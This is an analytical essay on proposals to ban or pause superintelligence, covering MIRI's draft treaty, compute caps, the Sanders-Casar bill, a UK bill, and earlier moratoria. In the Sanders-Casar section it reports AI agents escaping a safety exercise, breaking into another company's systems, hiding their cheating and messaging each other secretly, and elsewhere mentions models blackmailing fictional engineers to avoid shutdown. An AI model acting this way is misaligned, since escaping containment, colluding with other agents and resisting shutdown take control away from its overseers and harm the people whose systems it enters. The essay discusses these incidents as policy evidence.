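Scher and colleagues count the loss of beneficial AI as a real drawback of their plan, and the last stage of their timetable is the "safe implementation of superintelligence". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* helped to motivate the draft, want a ban because they expect superintelligence built with anything like current techniques to kill everyone. They don't claim that control is impossible in principle. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that every difficulty he listed would be possible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He worries that people must succeed on the first critical attempt.

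Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the book's website, that such a regime can't and "shouldn't last forever". They think AI research probably can't be stopped completely, and that keeping humanity permanently at its present level of ability would require draconian control of people's thoughts and activities. They also want humanity's descendants to be free to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

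They would prefer to end the halt after using the time to make people more intelligent through biotechnology. They hope for researchers who judge their own work so well that they would never expect a project to finish on time unless it would. Such people might manage the transition to superintelligence on the first attempt. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the same website, they suggest that eighty years, about as long as the world has lived with nuclear weapons, "might well be enough".

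If control is impossible, smarter researchers won't achieve it either, though they might prove that it can't be done. People could still carry out part of the plan, becoming more intelligent and settling other planets without machine superintelligence. But the ban would then have to last for ever, and people clever enough to understand why might also be able to evade it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that research can't be stopped completely, the treaty would probably only delay disaster. An eighty-year delay would still let nearly everyone alive today live out their lives.

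Research meant to satisfy the exit condition could also make the ban harder to enforce. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people studying existing models would learn enough to build much more efficient AI long before they learned enough to align it.

### How a fixed cap loosens

As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to produce an equally capable model, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples annually. A later one, by Ho and colleagues in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), is about sixfold. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years the cap is looser by a factor of

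g^t.

If the treaty's limit on computation loosens sixfold a year, it will be 6^5 = 7,776 times looser after five years. A run of 10^24 operations could then achieve what would have taken almost 10^28 when the treaty began.

Today's leading models are much closer to the cap than that. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations, which is less than a hundred times the treaty's cap. The table shows how long it would take for smaller runs to match today's 10^26-operation runs.

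| Yearly gain in efficiency | How much looser after five years | Until a run at the 10^24 cap matches it | Until an unmonitored 10^22 run matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 7,776 times | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| Threefold | 243 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 48 years | 97 years |
| 1% | 1.05 times | 463 years | 926 years |

The estimates in the first two rows come from years when companies could research freely and run large experiments. The treaty's research limits are meant to slow progress, and developers would also need approval to use a new discovery in any run above 10^22 operations. The estimates are therefore not forecasts of progress under the treaty, and nobody knows how fast that progress would be.

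A halt could last a few decades if efficiency improved by 10% a year, but a permanent halt would require efficiency gains to stop almost completely or reach some natural limit. Scher and colleagues doubt that such a limit is near, because people learn from far less data than current AI systems need. Progress can also come in jumps, which might arrive with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

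The technical body could respond by lowering the cap. Its director-general could do this immediately in an emergency, but the new limit would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Either superpower could therefore weaken the halt by refusing to approve a lower cap.

Lowering the cap would also mean that ordinary computers could exceed it. To offset five years of sixfold annual gains, the coalition would have to reduce the cap to about 1.3 × 10^20 operations. Judging by speed alone, one H100 chip could perform that many in a day and a half, and a typical home computer could do so in roughly five to fifteen days.

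### Whether anyone could verify it

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100 chips, but that finding clusters of fewer than a hundred might be quite difficult. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They therefore propose combining many imperfect methods, including sales records, inspections and asylum for whistleblowers.

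In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points, though he took some comfort from the small number of people involved. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

That works only while people do the research. Scher warned that if AI systems took over most of it, inspectors would have to check what existing models were being asked to do, which is much harder than spotting a large training run. The draft's assessment, made in August 2025, was that models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter, but that is out of date, since Claude has already found fixes for alignment failures in Anthropic's own experiments. A treaty signed now would probably need stricter controls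 on running models than the draft contains.

### Intrusion

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers and computing, a risk that contributes to the wider fear of global tyranny. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and international oversight.

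They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict weapons research. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. But the precedent is uncertain because the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the law violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the principles of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

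The comparison with their preferred alternative is strongest for a temporary halt that monitors data centres. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers might be infeasible and would certainly be morally undesirable, but a permanent halt might require it if efficiency kept improving. Their defence of the treaty's intrusiveness therefore depends partly on the treaty ending, or on the research ban working extremely well.

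### Defection

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no government that understood the danger would want to cheat, because building superintelligence would be suicide. They note that North Korea broke international rules to get nuclear weapons but hasn't started a nuclear war. If a reckless leader disagreed, a coalition of major powers could threaten force.

Scher and colleagues concede that a state might gamble on developing superintelligent AI if it expected a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. This is awkward for their argument that even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade governments to sign. A government that believed the 10% figure might sign to stop its rivals, then cheat because it found the risk acceptable for itself.

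The draft also leaves in place the chips and chip factories that a country could use to cheat. Scher and colleagues considered destroying them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided that safe uses of AI were too valuable to give up. They rely instead on early detection and enforcement, and mention, as an optional extra, switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

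A convincing proof that nobody can control a superintelligence would give more governments a reason to keep to the halt, since a government that accepted the proof could no longer hope to win the race by defecting. It would also rule out the way the treaty was meant to end, so the halt would have to last much longer.

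## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

The researchers who wrote MIRI's draft treaty hope it will end, although it contains no exit condition. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed an American bill, now numbered S. 5493, that would "permanently ban" superintelligence. Sanders's office announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill would also "temporarily pause" advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

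### What the bill would prohibit

The bill would ban any system that meets either part of its two-part definition of superintelligence. The first part became narrower before the sponsors unveiled the bill. In Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covered AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Under the finished bill, the system must exceed human cognitive ability, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

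This is still a much lower threshold than superintelligence in the usual sense, which greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every domain. A system slightly better than most people at most office work might qualify, depending on which people a court compared it with.

The second half, which closely resembles the definition in MIRI's draft, covers any system with sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It depends on what a system could do, regardless of its aims or how reliably it obeys. A superintelligence that could overthrow humanity if ordered to would therefore be illegal, even if its operators could prove that it always obeyed them.

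A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban, with advice from a board of experts. It would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

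Supervised destruction only works if people can still switch the system off and find its copies. If superintelligence can't be controlled, the department would have to act before it existed. To allow for this, the bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". It lists six of these, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence.

The pause would end on an administrative condition, once the department exists and has issued its rules. Companies would then submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would keep its ban until scientists agreed that development would be safe, whereas this pause could end while they still disagreed. The pause could also last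 longer for reasons unrelated to safety, such as Congress refusing to fund the department.

### The sponsors' reasons

Sanders said it is irresponsible to let AI companies make the technology more advanced when their leaders acknowledge that they don't fully understand it and that it is escaping their control. He fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, as well as damage to democratic institutions and the financial system. The sponsors also point out that people have recently used AI to create new viruses, and they worry that somebody could use it to make a biological weapon.

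The sponsors also argue that voluntary promises haven't worked. Meta said last year that it would "stop development" if its technology outpaced its ability to operate safely, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar commitments. On 3 September, the sponsors complained that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to act on these commitments. OpenAI's pause later that month made the complaint slightly out of date, but would be unlikely to satisfy them because the company decided for itself when to start again.

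Sanders and Casar don't base their case for a ban on an impossibility theorem. Sanders wants to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar wants to ban those "too powerful to control". Both phrases could describe a temporary or a permanent difficulty. If the companies just don't know how to control their systems yet, that supports the pause, but a permanent ban needs another reason.

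One possible reason is that superintelligent AI can't be controlled, in which case the bill's text is consistent with its sponsors' arguments. If it can be controlled, the bill would prohibit some systems that Sanders' and Casar's stated worry doesn't apply to.

The sponsors' objection to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" is a better reason for a permanent ban. An obedient superintelligence would give its owners enormous power, so solving the control problem might make this danger worse. The sponsors' summary mentions systems that could overthrow or undermine the US government. Someone who accepts this argument could support the permanent ban without believing that control is impossible, though public ownership or strict limits on use might address the same worry.

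Some of the bill's supporters don't seem to think control is impossible. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and people shouldn't gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. He called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which falls short of endorsing a permanent one.

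### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The sponsors' main example is an incident that became public in July 2026. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped the restricted environment of a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they were looking for answers to help them complete an assignment. The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

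Sanders' office said that the agents sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, including "We should obey collective", and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Sanders called the incident "a wake-up call" in an interview quoted by the newsletter Narativ. Casar concluded that superintelligence must be banned so that people never face machines they can't shut down.

An incident like this can show things that the 2021 containment theorem can't. Companies might never run the programs that defeat checkers in the theorem, but OpenAI's agents were real systems doing an ordinary assignment on finite computers. The incident also showed that a leading AI company could take almost two weeks to notice an escape, which no theorem could have predicted.

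But one failure can't show that every safeguard would fail. Better monitoring might have caught the agents within minutes. OpenAI's September pause followed another escape, which suggests that whatever the company changed after July wasn't enough, but two failures at one company don't show that control is impossible.

The incident also involved systems well short of superintelligence, which is alarming because more capable agents will presumably be harder to contain unless safeguards improve faster than the agents do. This is good evidence for stopping until safeguards improve, but weaker evidence for a ban that would continue afterward.

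### What could resume after the pause

The bill appears to allow advanced development to resume under the department's rules, but the ban on precursor traits would remain. Del Schlangen pointed out in the libertarian magazine Reason in November that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of these traits. The ban would also apply to systems that a company used only internally.

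The table lists five of the traits. Its last entry is probably the sixth, because the sponsors' announcement says the ban would also cover systems able to subvert shutdown commands.

| Trait | Do existing AI systems show it? |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development | Yes, by the sponsors' own account |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | Yes, by the sponsors' own account |
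| Helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Arguably, depending on how much help counts |
| Deceiving humans | Yes, since OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing |
| Modifying its own functions | Unclear, because an agent that edits its own instructions might or might not count |
| Subverting shutdown commands | At least in tests, where models have blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down |

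The first trait causes the most trouble. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also bans the capacity to "automate" research, and Schlangen notes that this word has no qualifier.

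AI research consists largely of writing software and running experiments. A model that does both very well for a bank or a hospital will also be useful to an AI company. Developers could comply by building general-purpose models that are worse at programming than today's, or narrow systems, such as ones that only predict the structure of proteins, since neither would count as frontier development.

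Read literally, the bill would let very little frontier development resume. After the pause formally ended, the precursor ban would still stop most of the same work, and that ban has no exit condition. Even a complete solution to the control problem would not change this, because the first trait does not depend on whether people can control the system.

The result could be less drastic in two ways. The department is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after making it unable to hack. That would be hard to do thoroughly, since writing secure software requires much of the same knowledge. The department might instead interpret the traits narrowly, perhaps deciding that a model "automates" research only if it can run a whole project without people. But a narrow interpretation might not survive in court. Since a 2024 Supreme Court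 decision, American courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law unless Congress gave the agency the power to decide.

### Existing systems and criminal penalties

Schlangen's main complaint is that the bill would punish people for what AI might do in the future and would outlaw the systems of today's leading companies. He seems to be right on the second point, given how the sponsors describe what current models can do. Because the bill uses the word "possess", it would also apply to people who have downloaded a capable model onto their own computers. MIRI's draft treaty is far more lenient here, since it would let people keep using existing models.

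Sanders and Casar might reply that they are worried about today's systems. Their case for the bill begins with AI that has already broken into other companies' computers. But Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. An AI system that can plan experiments and analyse results in medicine can probably do much the same in AI research, so the bill might prohibit some of the systems he hopes will produce those breakthroughs.

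Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they knowingly ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Developers know they can't reliably predict which abilities a large model will acquire during training, so a prosecutor could argue that anyone who starts a large enough training run is knowingly risking a banned trait. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak here because they can't be built by accident.

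The rule might still be justified. If a training run could produce something that kills everyone, people who start one without knowing what it will produce are taking a terrible risk with other people's lives. But the first trait includes the ability to speed up AI research, which is much less frightening in itself, and 20 years in prison is a severe punishment for failing to foresee that ability.

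The bill could also hamper safety research. Researchers sometimes train deceptive models to test methods of detecting deception. Under a literal reading of the ban, possessing such a model would be a crime, unless the department could grant exemptions. This research matters more if a country hopes to lift its ban one day, but even under a permanent ban, inspectors would benefit from better ways to recognise a dangerous system.

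### A permanent ban by one country

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, opposed the bill on the day its sponsors announced it. He has called for a federal AI agency since 2023, but he objects to a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. His position is close to a conditional moratorium, though he doesn't say how good the ideas would have to be.

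The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that wants an enforceable agreement between the United States and China, praised the sponsors but withheld its endorsement. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, said that "a more measured approach is necessary."

Under the bill, the new department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and the sponsors' summary adds export controls to prevent its development abroad. But the domestic ban would apply whether or not other countries joined. Casar answered critics who oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement by saying that letting companies set limits according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good argument for binding rules over voluntary ones, but it doesn't address the worry that China might build a superintelligence while American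 companies obeyed the law.

How serious that worry is depends partly on whether superintelligence can be controlled. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which assumes that the winner can control it. If nobody can, the United States would lose nothing worth having by dropping out of the race. A foreign superintelligence would still endanger Americans, so the country would need the agreements anyway.

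A permanent ban gives up much more if control is possible, because it would forgo whatever cures and inventions a controlled superintelligence might produce. It would also have no procedure for reconsidering once somebody showed how to build one. Cerón Uribe's remark that superintelligence could go "extremely right" suggests how large that loss might be. Supporters reply that the gamble isn't worth taking, which is persuasive while the odds are as bad as Cerón Uribe and Scholz believe, but a permanent ban would still apply if the odds became very good.

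### How permanent a statute is

In ordinary law, "permanent" means only that a statute has no expiry date. Congress can still repeal or replace it, and no Congress can stop a later one from doing so. The Supreme Court stated this principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810). Repeal takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber if the president vetoes it. Treaties can be harder to change, because other governments also have to agree.

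The ban is less absolute than it sounds, because if researchers found a convincing way to control superintelligence in 2040, Congress could legalise it that year. The sponsors can therefore support a permanent ban without claiming to know that control will never be possible. They need only believe that superintelligence should be prohibited unless Congress votes to allow it.

Congress could also repeal the ban for bad reasons. A conditional moratorium specifies what evidence legislators should wait for, though they can ignore it. The bill's permanent part sets no standard for repeal. A future majority could lift it because a rival country was ahead or the companies had lobbied well, without any finding that superintelligence was safe. A ban enacted because control was thought impossible would be just as easy to repeal, since Congress wouldn't be legally bound by an impossibility proof either.

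Enforcement of the ban could weaken without a repeal. Congress could cut the department's budget, or a president could appoint a head who read the definitions so narrowly that the ban covered almost nothing. The temporary pause might then outlast the ban in practice, because the pause doesn't end until the department issues rules.

The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If both chambers do not pass it before that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

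### The British bill

A British bill has a similar structure. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which was written by ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti runs, with help from a parliamentary lawyer. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, it would prohibit the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom, monitor and restrict its precursors, and start the government on negotiations for an international agreement. ControlAI describes the domestic ban as a first step towards that agreement. Giving priority to the agreement is sensible because a British ban alone would not restrict the leading American and Chinese developers.

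On 15 September, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament had asked Andy Burnham's government to support the bill, but the government had said it was not the right approach. Without government support, the bill will probably fail. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, which means it comes from an individual legislator rather than the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

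Parliament is still interested in the subject, however. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists a "power to stop" and enforceable containment among the gaps in Britain's safeguards. A power to stop can be used against one dangerous system at a time, so the government could adopt it without deciding whether superintelligence in general is controllable.

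### A narrower ban on self-improvement

Casar has begun to promote a narrower measure. In November he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the next Congress and might attract some Republicans. He said the restriction should apply "until we have better control on the situation", which would make it a conditional moratorium, unlike the permanent ban in his September bill.

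Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already planned a similar bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, it would make self-improving AI illegal until the federal government had safeguards in place, and offenders could face criminal penalties. Khanna was still planning the bill when Stan reported on it in late September, and Casar's bill is so far only an idea.

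A ban on self-improvement fits the impossibility arguments better than a ban on all superintelligence. Yampolskiy's hardest case is a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself, and Gumbau Mezquita's theorem concerns programs that turn into different programs. If a law prevented that kind of change, the system people were trying to control would at least stay the same long enough for them to study it. They might still fail, since a superintelligence built slowly by human researchers could be just as dangerous once finished.

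The ban is again hard to define. When asked how it would work, Casar pointed to his September bill, but Schlangen found that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The term could cover anything from an AI system designing and training its successor without human involvement to an engineer asking a chatbot to fix a line of training code. Banning only full automation might have little immediate effect if companies kept a person nominally in charge. Banning the whole range would force the leading companies to give up tools they already depend on, and would slow frontier development a great deal without stopping it.

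## Three earlier moratoria and what became of them

Casar's idea of banning self-improving AI until people have better control of it has precedents outside AI. In 1974 biologists suspended some genetic experiments, and seven months later they resumed most of them. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) set commercial catch limits at zero pending a scientific assessment, and the limits are still zero. In 1991 the countries that govern Antarctica banned mining there, with no expiry date. The outcomes differed partly because of the technical questions, and partly because of who had to agree before each halt could end and what happened if they didn't agree.

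### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from two unrelated organisms and join the pieces into recombinant DNA. They copied it by putting it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford had planned to do this with genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Berg postponed the experiment after a colleague telephoned in alarm.

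In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The halt was to last until scientists had either "better evaluated" the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. Neither condition required proof of safety. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, which set an approximate date for reconsidering the halt.

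Everyone complied with the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the halt, and another scientist asked him what had changed in six months.

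At the meeting, Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, promoted using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. A group worked late that night and had a design for a safer virus by morning. On the last day Brenner proposed a vote on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Berg saw the raised hands and recorded an overwhelming consensus. Only four or five people opposed the organisers' full statement. Watson and Stanley Cohen were among them, and Cohen complained that he hadn't seen the wording.

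The halt ended for some experiments but not others. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment to match the estimated risk. Researchers had to stop sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth at the low-risk level, and they needed air locks and showers at the high-risk level. The statement still deferred work with DNA from highly dangerous organisms, with toxin genes, and with more than ten litres of any culture that could make harmful products.

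A committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules the next day. In June 1976 the NIH replaced it with stricter guidelines (NIH 1976). Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Because the guidelines were not law, the NIH could revise them as evidence came in, and it relaxed them in January 1979 after experiments with *E. coli* had caused no harm.

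The "or" in the 1974 letter probably mattered a great deal. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH after Asilomar, points out that the experiments people feared were the ones needed to find out how dangerous they were. Requiring a full evaluation first might therefore have set an impossible condition. Containment let the biologists resume before they knew the dangers. They were open about this, and Berg and colleagues wrote that few people, if any, thought the methods were free of risk.

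A less reassuring reason the halt ended quickly is that most of the people judging the risks wanted to do the experiments. Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, asked the meeting to continue the halt until the public had a say, but the meeting never formally discussed the request. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, conclude that the fears of 1975 were greatly overstated. Those who voted to end the halt turned out to be right, but they couldn't have known that at the time.

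### Commercial whaling

In 1972 a United Nations conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission, which then had 14 member governments, refused. By 1982 it had many more members, and they voted for a halt by 25 to 7, with five abstentions. *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* (Caron, 1995) gives the figures and explains the voting rule. Changing catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes cast, which was 24 of 32, so the halt passed with one more vote than it needed.

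The decision set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. It also committed the IWC to assess the effects by 1990 and "consider" other limits, but it didn't say what finding would end the halt. Caron notes that lifting the ban also takes three-quarters of the votes, because the decision called for a reassessment but did not require members to vote again to keep the ban.

The IWC's scientists spent more than eight years on a new way to set catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure. It needs only records of past catches and estimates of whale numbers from surveys. Its core is the Catch Limit Algorithm, which fits a simple model of population growth to those data. Let P be the number of whales now, D that number as a fraction of the population before whaling, and μ a measure of how fast the population can grow. If D is above 0.54, the yearly catch limit is

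3μ(D − 0.54)P,

and otherwise it is zero. For example, 10,000 whales at 80% of their original number, with μ at 0.02, would give a limit of 156.

Nobody knows D or μ exactly, so the algorithm calculates the limit for a wide range of possible values, gives more weight to those that fit the data, and picks a result slightly below the middle. If the surveys are poor, many of the possible values of D are below 0.54 and give a limit of zero, which lowers the final figure. The procedure errs towards refusal, like the cautious checker that blocks any program it can't clear.

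The International Whaling Commission (IWC) accepted the procedure in 1994. Its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) described the procedure as completing the "main scientific component" of a future system for managing whaling, but kept the ban until members had also agreed on inspectors, observers and ways to keep total catches within the limits. These safeguards mattered because no algorithm can set safe limits from false records, and the IWC had recently learned that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including many blue, humpback and right whales.

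Negotiations over the remaining conditions lasted another twelve years. According to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, governments discussed satellite tracking, DNA registers of dead whales, animal welfare and who would pay. In 2004 the chair proposed a package that would have confined whaling to national waters for perhaps the first five years. Some governments objected to linking adoption of the package in any way to lifting the ban. Japan's version, which would have lifted the ban, lost 29 to 23 in 2005, and the talks reached an impasse the next year.

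Governments that objected to the link were unlikely to accept any inspection scheme as a reason to resume whaling. Many members had stopped regarding whales as a stock to manage and now opposed commercial whaling altogether. The International Whaling Commission lists differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling among the causes of the 1982 decision, so this disagreement existed from the start. But the text of the decision gave only scientific reasons, and the scientists believed those were the real ones. Philip Hammond, who chaired their committee, resigned in 1993, saying it was unacceptable for a body that manages whaling "not to have a workable procedure on its books".

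The voting rule then kept the ban in place even when opinion was evenly divided. *Another close call* reports that in 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the ban "no longer necessary". Lifting it would have taken 49 of the 65 votes cast. If the 1982 decision had instead been due to expire unless three-quarters of members renewed it, the same governments with the same opinions would have let the ban lapse, judging by the 2005 vote, in which 56% opposed Japan's proposal.

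Countries that wanted to hunt found other ways to do so:

- Norway used its right to object to the 1982 decision, so the ban has never bound it. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993.
- Iceland left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it from the ban. The International Whaling Commission's *2002 Special Meeting* (2002) records that members accepted its return by 19 votes to 18. It resumed commercial whaling in 2006.
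- Japan hunted for years under an exception for scientific research, then left the IWC in 2019. It now hunts commercially as a non-member.

Some of the pressure to comply came from the United States. A 1979 law required it to cut a country's fishing rights in American waters by at least half if that country undermined the IWC's work. Even so, the EIA, a British campaign group, reports in *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) that the three countries have killed more than 44,000 whales since 1986. The group still credits the ban with saving several species from extinction.

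### Antarctic mining

In 1988 governments finished negotiating an agreement that would have allowed carefully regulated mining in Antarctica. It needed the support of every country with a territorial claim there, and two of them, Australia and France, turned against it. They pushed instead for the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (the Madrid Protocol), which prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research.

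This ban doesn't expire in 2048, though Tracey, a policy officer at the Australian Antarctic Division, notes in *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* that people often misunderstand this. Until then, the Consultative Parties (the countries with voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty) can change the Protocol only if they all agree. From 2048, any one of them can request a conference to review how it is working.

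That conference could not easily lift the ban. According to *Introducing the Protocol*, from the environmental coalition ASOC, a majority of the Consultative Parties would have to adopt the change, including three-quarters of the 26 that held that status in 1991. Three-quarters of the current parties would then have to ratify it, including all of the original 26, so each of those 26 countries has a veto.

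Even a change with enough votes could not leave mining unregulated. According to the official notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013*, the ban stays unless a "binding legal regime" for mining is in force. The Protocol says that this regime must include an agreed way to decide whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions. However, if governments adopt a change and it has not taken effect within three years, any country can give two years' notice and leave the Protocol. A single veto could therefore keep the ban formally in place while the countries that wanted to mine left the Protocol.

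These rules have faced little pressure. No country was mining in Antarctica in 1991, and ice and distance would make it very expensive to start. In 2016 the parties reaffirmed their "strong and unequivocal commitment" to the ban. That is encouraging, but the commitment was easy to make because nobody is ready to mine there.

### Voting rules and defaults

| | Recombinant DNA | Commercial whaling | Antarctic mining |
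|---|---|---|---|
| Exit condition | Better evaluation of the hazards, or adequate containment | A scientific assessment by 1990; later, an agreed inspection scheme as well | A binding regime to regulate mining |
| Who judged it | Mainly biologists in the field | Member governments, with scientific advice | The Consultative Parties |
| Voting rule | A show of hands | Three-quarters of votes cast | Unanimity until 2048; after a review, special majorities and a veto for each of the original 26 |
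| Demand for the activity | Strong and growing | Strong in a few countries | Very little so far |
| Outcome | Most work resumed after seven months | Ban still in force, but three countries hunt commercially | Ban still in force, with no expiry date |

Disagreement prolongs the whaling and mining bans, because a minority can block any change. It would probably have shortened the Asilomar moratorium, because only a promise bound the biologists. David Baltimore warned them at the start that if they couldn't reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to. Governments that halted AI would have to choose whether disagreement would prolong the halt or end it. Under MIRI's draft treaty, for instance, disagreement between the United States and China would keep the halt in place, while the Statement on Superintelligence doesn't specify who would decide whether to lift the ban.

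A strict voting rule can also make a ban permanent for reasons unrelated to its stated condition. In the whaling case, members could keep refusing to lift the ban after the scientists had finished their work. That should worry anyone who wants a halt on AI to end once researchers solve control. Someone who thinks control is impossible would see the same rule as protection against a majority that loses patience.

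### Where the comparison with AI fails

Secrecy would be a bigger problem for an AI halt than it was for the 1974 halt. Fredrickson describes experimental science as the opposite of secretive, because researchers earn credit by publishing. A biologist who secretly broke the 1974 halt would have gained little, but an AI company can profit from a model without revealing how it was trained. A determined government can also hide a great deal, as the Soviet Union did when it concealed large whale catches by fleets of ships at sea.

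Far more money is also at stake in AI. Recombinant DNA had obvious commercial promise even during the halt. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, naming as inventors two scientists who had signed the letter calling for the halt. One of them co-founded Genentech, but not until 1976. Within a few years, university researchers racing to clone the insulin gene had broken the safety rules. An AI halt would face that kind of pressure from the first day, because companies have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the technology. Most of the biologists also depended on NIH grants, which the agency could withdraw, but the leading AI companies don't depend on them.

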